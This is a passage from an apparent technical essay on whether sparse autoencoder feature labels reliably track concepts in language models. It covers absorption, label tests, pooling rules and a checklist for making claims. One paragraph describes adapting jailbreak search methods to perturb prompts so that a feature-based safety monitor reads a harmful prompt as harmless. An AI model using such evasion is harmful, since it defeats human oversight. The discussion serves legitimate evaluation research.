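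Every feature gets five labels this way, even one with a single meaning, so only large differences between the labels are evidence of several meanings. To test the labels on GPT-2 XL neurons, the PRISM team had texts written to match each label and compared the neuron's values on them with its values on control texts. The best of a neuron's five labels had an average AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, but the best of five labels taken at random from other neurons still reached 0.65. The average label scored 0.65 when it was the neuron's own and 0.52 when it came from another neuron. The labels are therefore informative, but much less so than 0.85 suggests.

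### Labels written from the strongest examples

Templeton and colleagues found that strong activations fit a feature's description better than weak ones. One reason is that most labels are based on only the strongest examples. Puri and colleagues take the 1,000 sentences with the highest values, out of about 89 million, and show a random 15 of them to the model that writes the label. If a feature fires on 1% of all sentences, its label is based on the top 0.1% of the sentences that activate it.

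How much the weak activations matter depends on how one uses the feature. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens, with a value of 10 on each of 10 tokens about dogs and 0.5 on each of 90 tokens about other things. If any value above zero counts as detecting dogs, the feature's precision is 10%. If only values above 1 count, its precision is 100%. The dog tokens account for 69% of its total activation. A claim about precision is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

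Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, base labels on the whole range of activations instead. They divide a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and draw 100 examples, giving more weight to bins with few activations so that rare, strong cases still appear. They also point out that a feature may fire on one token because of an earlier one, since attention brings in information from earlier positions. For example, one of their features fires on references to things already mentioned in the text. A model given only the firing tokens may find nothing in common and produce a label like "variety of words on variety of topics". They therefore trace which earlier tokens contributed through attention and leave the rest of the text out of the labeling model's input. Their features come from transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate an MLP block, but the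 same problem applies to any feature in a model with attention.

### What a zero means for a rare concept

When a concept is rare, a text that doesn't activate its feature will almost always lack the concept, even if the feature detects it poorly. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions dogs, and a dog feature activates on half of those texts and on no others. Of the texts where it is inactive, 99.95% don't mention dogs. But guessing "no dogs" for every text would be right 99.9% of the time. Recall, which is 50% here, measures how much the feature's inactivity adds to that guess, unlike the 99.95% figure.

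### Feature absorption

One cause of low recall follows from the pressure for sparsity. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found it in *A is for Absorption* while studying how Gemma-2-2B represents the first letter of a word. They gave the model a word, asked for its first letter, and looked for features that fire on words starting with a given letter.

In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same hidden state correctly classifies the word as starting with S. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has a small component along the probe's direction for S.

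That component is about a fifth as large as feature 6510's, as measured by cosine similarity. But feature 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 fires on other words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. To check that the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set feature 1085 to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. After they removed the component along the probe's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

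They call this feature absorption. It can arise whenever one concept always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". To see why training favours it, suppose that $(1, 0)$ stands for "starts with S" and $(0, 1)$ for everything else about the word "short". The hidden state is then $(1, 0)$ for another S-word, such as "sun", and $(1, 1)$ for "short". Two dictionaries reconstruct both states perfectly:

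| Feature directions | Code for "sun" | Code for "short" | L1 penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | $2\lambda$ |
| $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty because it needs only one feature for "short". A limit on the number of active features favors it for the same reason. An ordinary ReLU encoder with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ can produce this dictionary's codes exactly. For "short", the dot product with the first row is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the S feature is off. Someone who studied this feature on words like "sun" would have no reason to suspect that it is off for "short".

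The hidden state still contains the information. Its projection onto $(1, 0)$ is 1 for both words, so a linear probe can detect the concept even when the feature misses it. Comparing a feature's value with the hidden state's projection onto the feature's direction can therefore help find absorbed cases, though projections also pick up interference from other features.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data. A small SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but it showed absorption when one of them occurred only alongside another. In real models, they found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main features don't activate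 at all and a single other feature clearly takes their place.

First letters are an extreme case, since every word implies one. Fewer words imply "dog", but a large dictionary might have a spaniel feature that absorbs "dog" in the same way. Pooling gives some protection if the text also contains the word "dog", but none if it uses only "spaniel", because the dog feature would never activate.

The number of features active per token also affects which kind of error is more likely. The first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with many. None of these features performed as well as the linear probe.

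### Concepts split between features

A dictionary can also split a concept between several features. In a dictionary for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that such features tend to divide the examples between them because, if they overlapped heavily, many would fire at once, which sparsity discourages.

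Splitting is less harmful than absorption, because the features together still cover the concept and their labels can reveal the division. Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by adding features to a small classifier one at a time. If the second feature clearly raises the F1 score, the two probably share the concept. A researcher can then count the concept as present when any feature in the set passes its own threshold, although each added feature adds false alarms.

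A concept can also be divided more subtly, among features that fire in different contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls this feature sharding. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the hidden state changed the model's predictions in much the same way. Zhang and Wang also imagine a "color" feature that fires only in certain contexts while other features cover the rest. Its label would probably mention the colour but not the context, so when it didn't fire in other contexts, the label would wrongly suggest that the colour was absent.

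### Sensitivity to similar texts

Absorption tests need a concept with known answers, such as spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure missed cases without naming a concept. They collect 15 short excerpts on which a feature fires, and GPT-4.1-mini writes ten new texts like them without seeing any label. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

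They applied this to Google's dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. In tests on smaller dictionaries, sensitivity also fell with size for all seven types of SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. At a given size, dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity, which fits the pattern for absorption.

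A feature with a clear label can still have low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features in a million-feature dictionary that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. To check whether the generated texts were simply poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people texts on which a feature had failed to fire, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, almost the same as the 83% for real examples.

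These figures probably make features look more reliable than they are. Tian and colleagues cut each feature's examples to about 20 tokens and kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of them. Together with a rule against rare features, this excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. Many of the excluded features may depend on longer context, which a detector of tone or intent would need. Tian and colleagues also seem to have counted any activation, however weak, as a success, so sensitivity would be lower with a threshold.

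A feature can also have high sensitivity despite absorption. Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature fires on texts like those that already activate it, while recall for a concept also depends on examples that look quite different. A feature for the letter S might fire on "sun", "sand" and "silver" but miss "short". New texts that imitate the first three examples may never include "short", so the feature could still get a perfect sensitivity score.

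People who want to avoid detection may produce such examples deliberately. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a search method first used to find prompts that make models produce harmful output and adapts it to find changes to a prompt that alter which features fire. An attacker could use such changes to make a harmful prompt look harmless to a monitor that reads features. Scores on ordinary text, such as Tian and colleagues' averages, don't guarantee that a monitor would detect the altered prompt.

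### Pooling in the labels

A model labels a feature from its strongest example texts, and choosing those texts requires a pooling rule, which turns each text's token values into a single score. Most methods rank texts by their highest token value. Puri and colleagues do this to choose examples for labeling, then test the labels with the maximum absolute value over tokens. PRISM ranks 512-token excerpts by their mean token value.

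Zhang and Wang use both kinds of rule in their evaluation method, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). One version of the test ranks texts by maximum activation, for questions about single tokens, and the other by summed activation, for questions about whole sentences. All their sequences have 16 tokens, so the sum gives the same order as the mean.

The rule can change the label. Suppose a feature has these values on two excerpts of 20 tokens:

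| Excerpt | Feature values | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| News item that mentions a politician's dog | 8 at "dog", 0 elsewhere | **8** | 0.4 |
| Leaflet on pet care without the word "dog" | 1 at every token | 1 | **1** |

If many texts resemble these two, ranking them by maximum activation will put texts with scattered mentions of dogs at the top, and the feature's label will be something like "the word dog". Ranking by the mean will put leaflets at the top, and the label will be "pet care". Each label is correct under the rule that produced it but can mislead when used with the other rule. Someone who takes the label "the word dog" from a website and then ranks documents by the mean may get a list of leaflets about vaccinating cats. Someone who applies "pet care" to maximum values will think that the news item is about pet care.

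Labels also depend on the instructions and the length of the examples. Puri and colleagues split their corpus into sentences of about 26 tokens on average and tell the model to focus on the highlighted tokens, ignoring the wider context unless necessary. A label made this way can hardly describe the tone of a whole document, even if the feature tracks it. This supports the suspicion in the AxBench study that features chosen by label did poorly partly because their labels were token-level.

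Labels in ordinary language can also be ambiguous. The label "color" could mean the word itself, its variants, or anything that names a colour. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small formal language that marks these differences. It can also restrict a label to a context, so that a pattern for colours in politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". These labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for one common method.

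### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Researchers test feature labels in several ways. In a detection test, a language model receives a label and a set of texts, and picks the texts that fit the label. The feature fires on some of these texts, and the others are chosen at random. Fuzzing is similar, but the model judges whether highlighted tokens in the texts fit the label. In a generation test, a model writes new texts from the label alone, and researchers check whether the feature fires on them.

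Boggust and colleagues compare generation to a measure of precision and detection to a measure of recall, because they are judging the label as a description of the feature. The terms are reversed for someone who uses the feature to detect the concept in its label. Generation then estimates recall, because it tests whether texts with the concept activate the feature, and detection estimates precision, because it tests whether texts that activate the feature have the concept. Detection can't estimate recall for a rare concept. In the earlier example, one text in 1,000 mentions dogs and the dog feature misses half of those texts, so on average only about one in 2,000 random texts that don't activate the feature would mention dogs.

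The tests can give different results for the same label. One of Puri and colleagues' features fires on the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its label is just "belt". The label fits the texts that activate the feature, so it scores well on tests that start from those texts. But texts generated from the label are about ordinary belts and don't activate the feature. A label that is too narrow gives the opposite result. If a general dog feature were labelled "golden retrievers", texts generated from the label would activate it, but most of the texts that activate it would not fit the label.

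Fuzzing can show whether a label describes the words a feature fires on. If a feature fires only on the word "the" in a veterinary article, the label "animal health" could pass a detection test because the text as a whole fits. The label should fail a fuzzing test, in which the model judges the highlighted tokens. However, fuzzing can also give a low score to a correct label if the feature tracks a broad topic but fires on commas.

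FADE's clarity score is a generation test. It equals $|2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1|$ for generated texts against random ones, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its responsiveness score applies the same formula to natural texts that a language model has rated for the concept. Purity is the average precision on the rated texts over all possible thresholds. For Google's dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores were:

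| Labels | Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | about 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | about 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A clarity of 0.43 corresponds to an average AUROC of at most about 0.72, and a clarity of 0.29 to at most about 0.65. The scores for natural texts are higher, which suggests that missed cases are a bigger problem than false alarms for these labels. But purity overstates precision on ordinary text. Texts from the top 5% of a feature's activations make up about a third of the rated sample, so the concept is much more common in that sample than in the corpus.

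Part of the low recall comes from the labels rather than the features. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write labels, using the feature's activation on generated texts as the reward. On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21 and 28 out of 100 on a generation test. Labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same platform scored 40 and 49, and SAEExplainer's scored 46 and 55. All three sets of labels described the same features, so better labels alone roughly doubled the score.

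In one example, the default label describes coding syntax and web development, and a text written from it gives the feature an activation of 0. SAEExplainer's label mentions the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and its text gives an activation of 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6. The reward for a label was the highest activation that any of its texts produced, which favours narrow labels. SAEExplainer's labels may therefore leave out weaker or less typical cases that also activate the feature.

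DAME addresses a different weakness of yes-or-no tests, that they ignore how strongly a feature fires. A language model is given a label and three texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and has to rank the texts by activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Zhang and Wang tested this on 80 artificial features, pairing each correct label with one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no scoring was bound to do poorly here because each feature fires on both kinds of trigger, but the result still matters to anyone who sets a threshold between them.

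Across more than 600 real dictionaries, the model found the exact order 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small and was not significant for JumpReLU dictionaries, but it still matters because sorting features by strength on a prompt tends to bring up features from that top quarter.

### Tracking a concept and using it

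A feature can detect a concept accurately without affecting what the model does. Chanin and colleagues found that after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has already moved the information about a word's first letter to the position where the model gives its answer. Changing features at the word itself then has little effect, even if one of them still identifies the letter correctly.

FADE measures a feature's influence by having the model continue random texts while the feature is set to various multiples of its highest value, up to 50 times in either direction. The faithfulness score is the largest increase in the share of continuations with the concept, divided by the largest possible increase. In one comparison, labels based on the texts that activate a feature averaged 0.21, and labels based on the output words that the feature promotes averaged 0.29. A feature may therefore need one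 label for what activates it and another for what it does. A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the feature at ordinary strength, because the score takes the best result from tests that include very large changes.

This matters for claims about why a model gave a certain answer, which need an experiment that changes the feature in that situation. It doesn't matter to someone who uses the model only to find out what a text contains.

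### A checklist

A claim that a feature fires on a concept is defensible if its author has done the following:

1. **Specify the measurement.** Give the model, layer, dictionary, feature number, pooling rule and threshold, and check that the label comes from a similar pooling rule.
2. **Define the concept first.** Write down what counts, including borderline cases, before looking at the feature's strongest examples.
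3. **Measure precision.** Sample texts from the whole range above the threshold and have someone who can't see the values judge them. If 90 of 100 have the concept, the true share is probably between 83% and 94%.
4. **Measure recall separately.** Collect texts with the concept from a source that doesn't depend on the feature, and include unusual cases, such as spaniels for a dog feature.
5. **Investigate the misses.** See which other features fire on the missed texts, and whether a linear probe or the projection onto the feature's direction still detects the concept.
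6. **Separate the concept from its words.** Test texts that use the typical words without the concept, and texts that express the concept without those words.
7. **Match the intended use.** Repeat the test on texts of the same kind and length, with a realistic share of texts that have the concept.
8. **Compare with simpler methods.** Report the results of a word count and a linear probe on the same texts.
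9. **Test influence only if the claim needs it.** To say that the model used the concept, change the feature at ordinary strength and measure the effect on the output.
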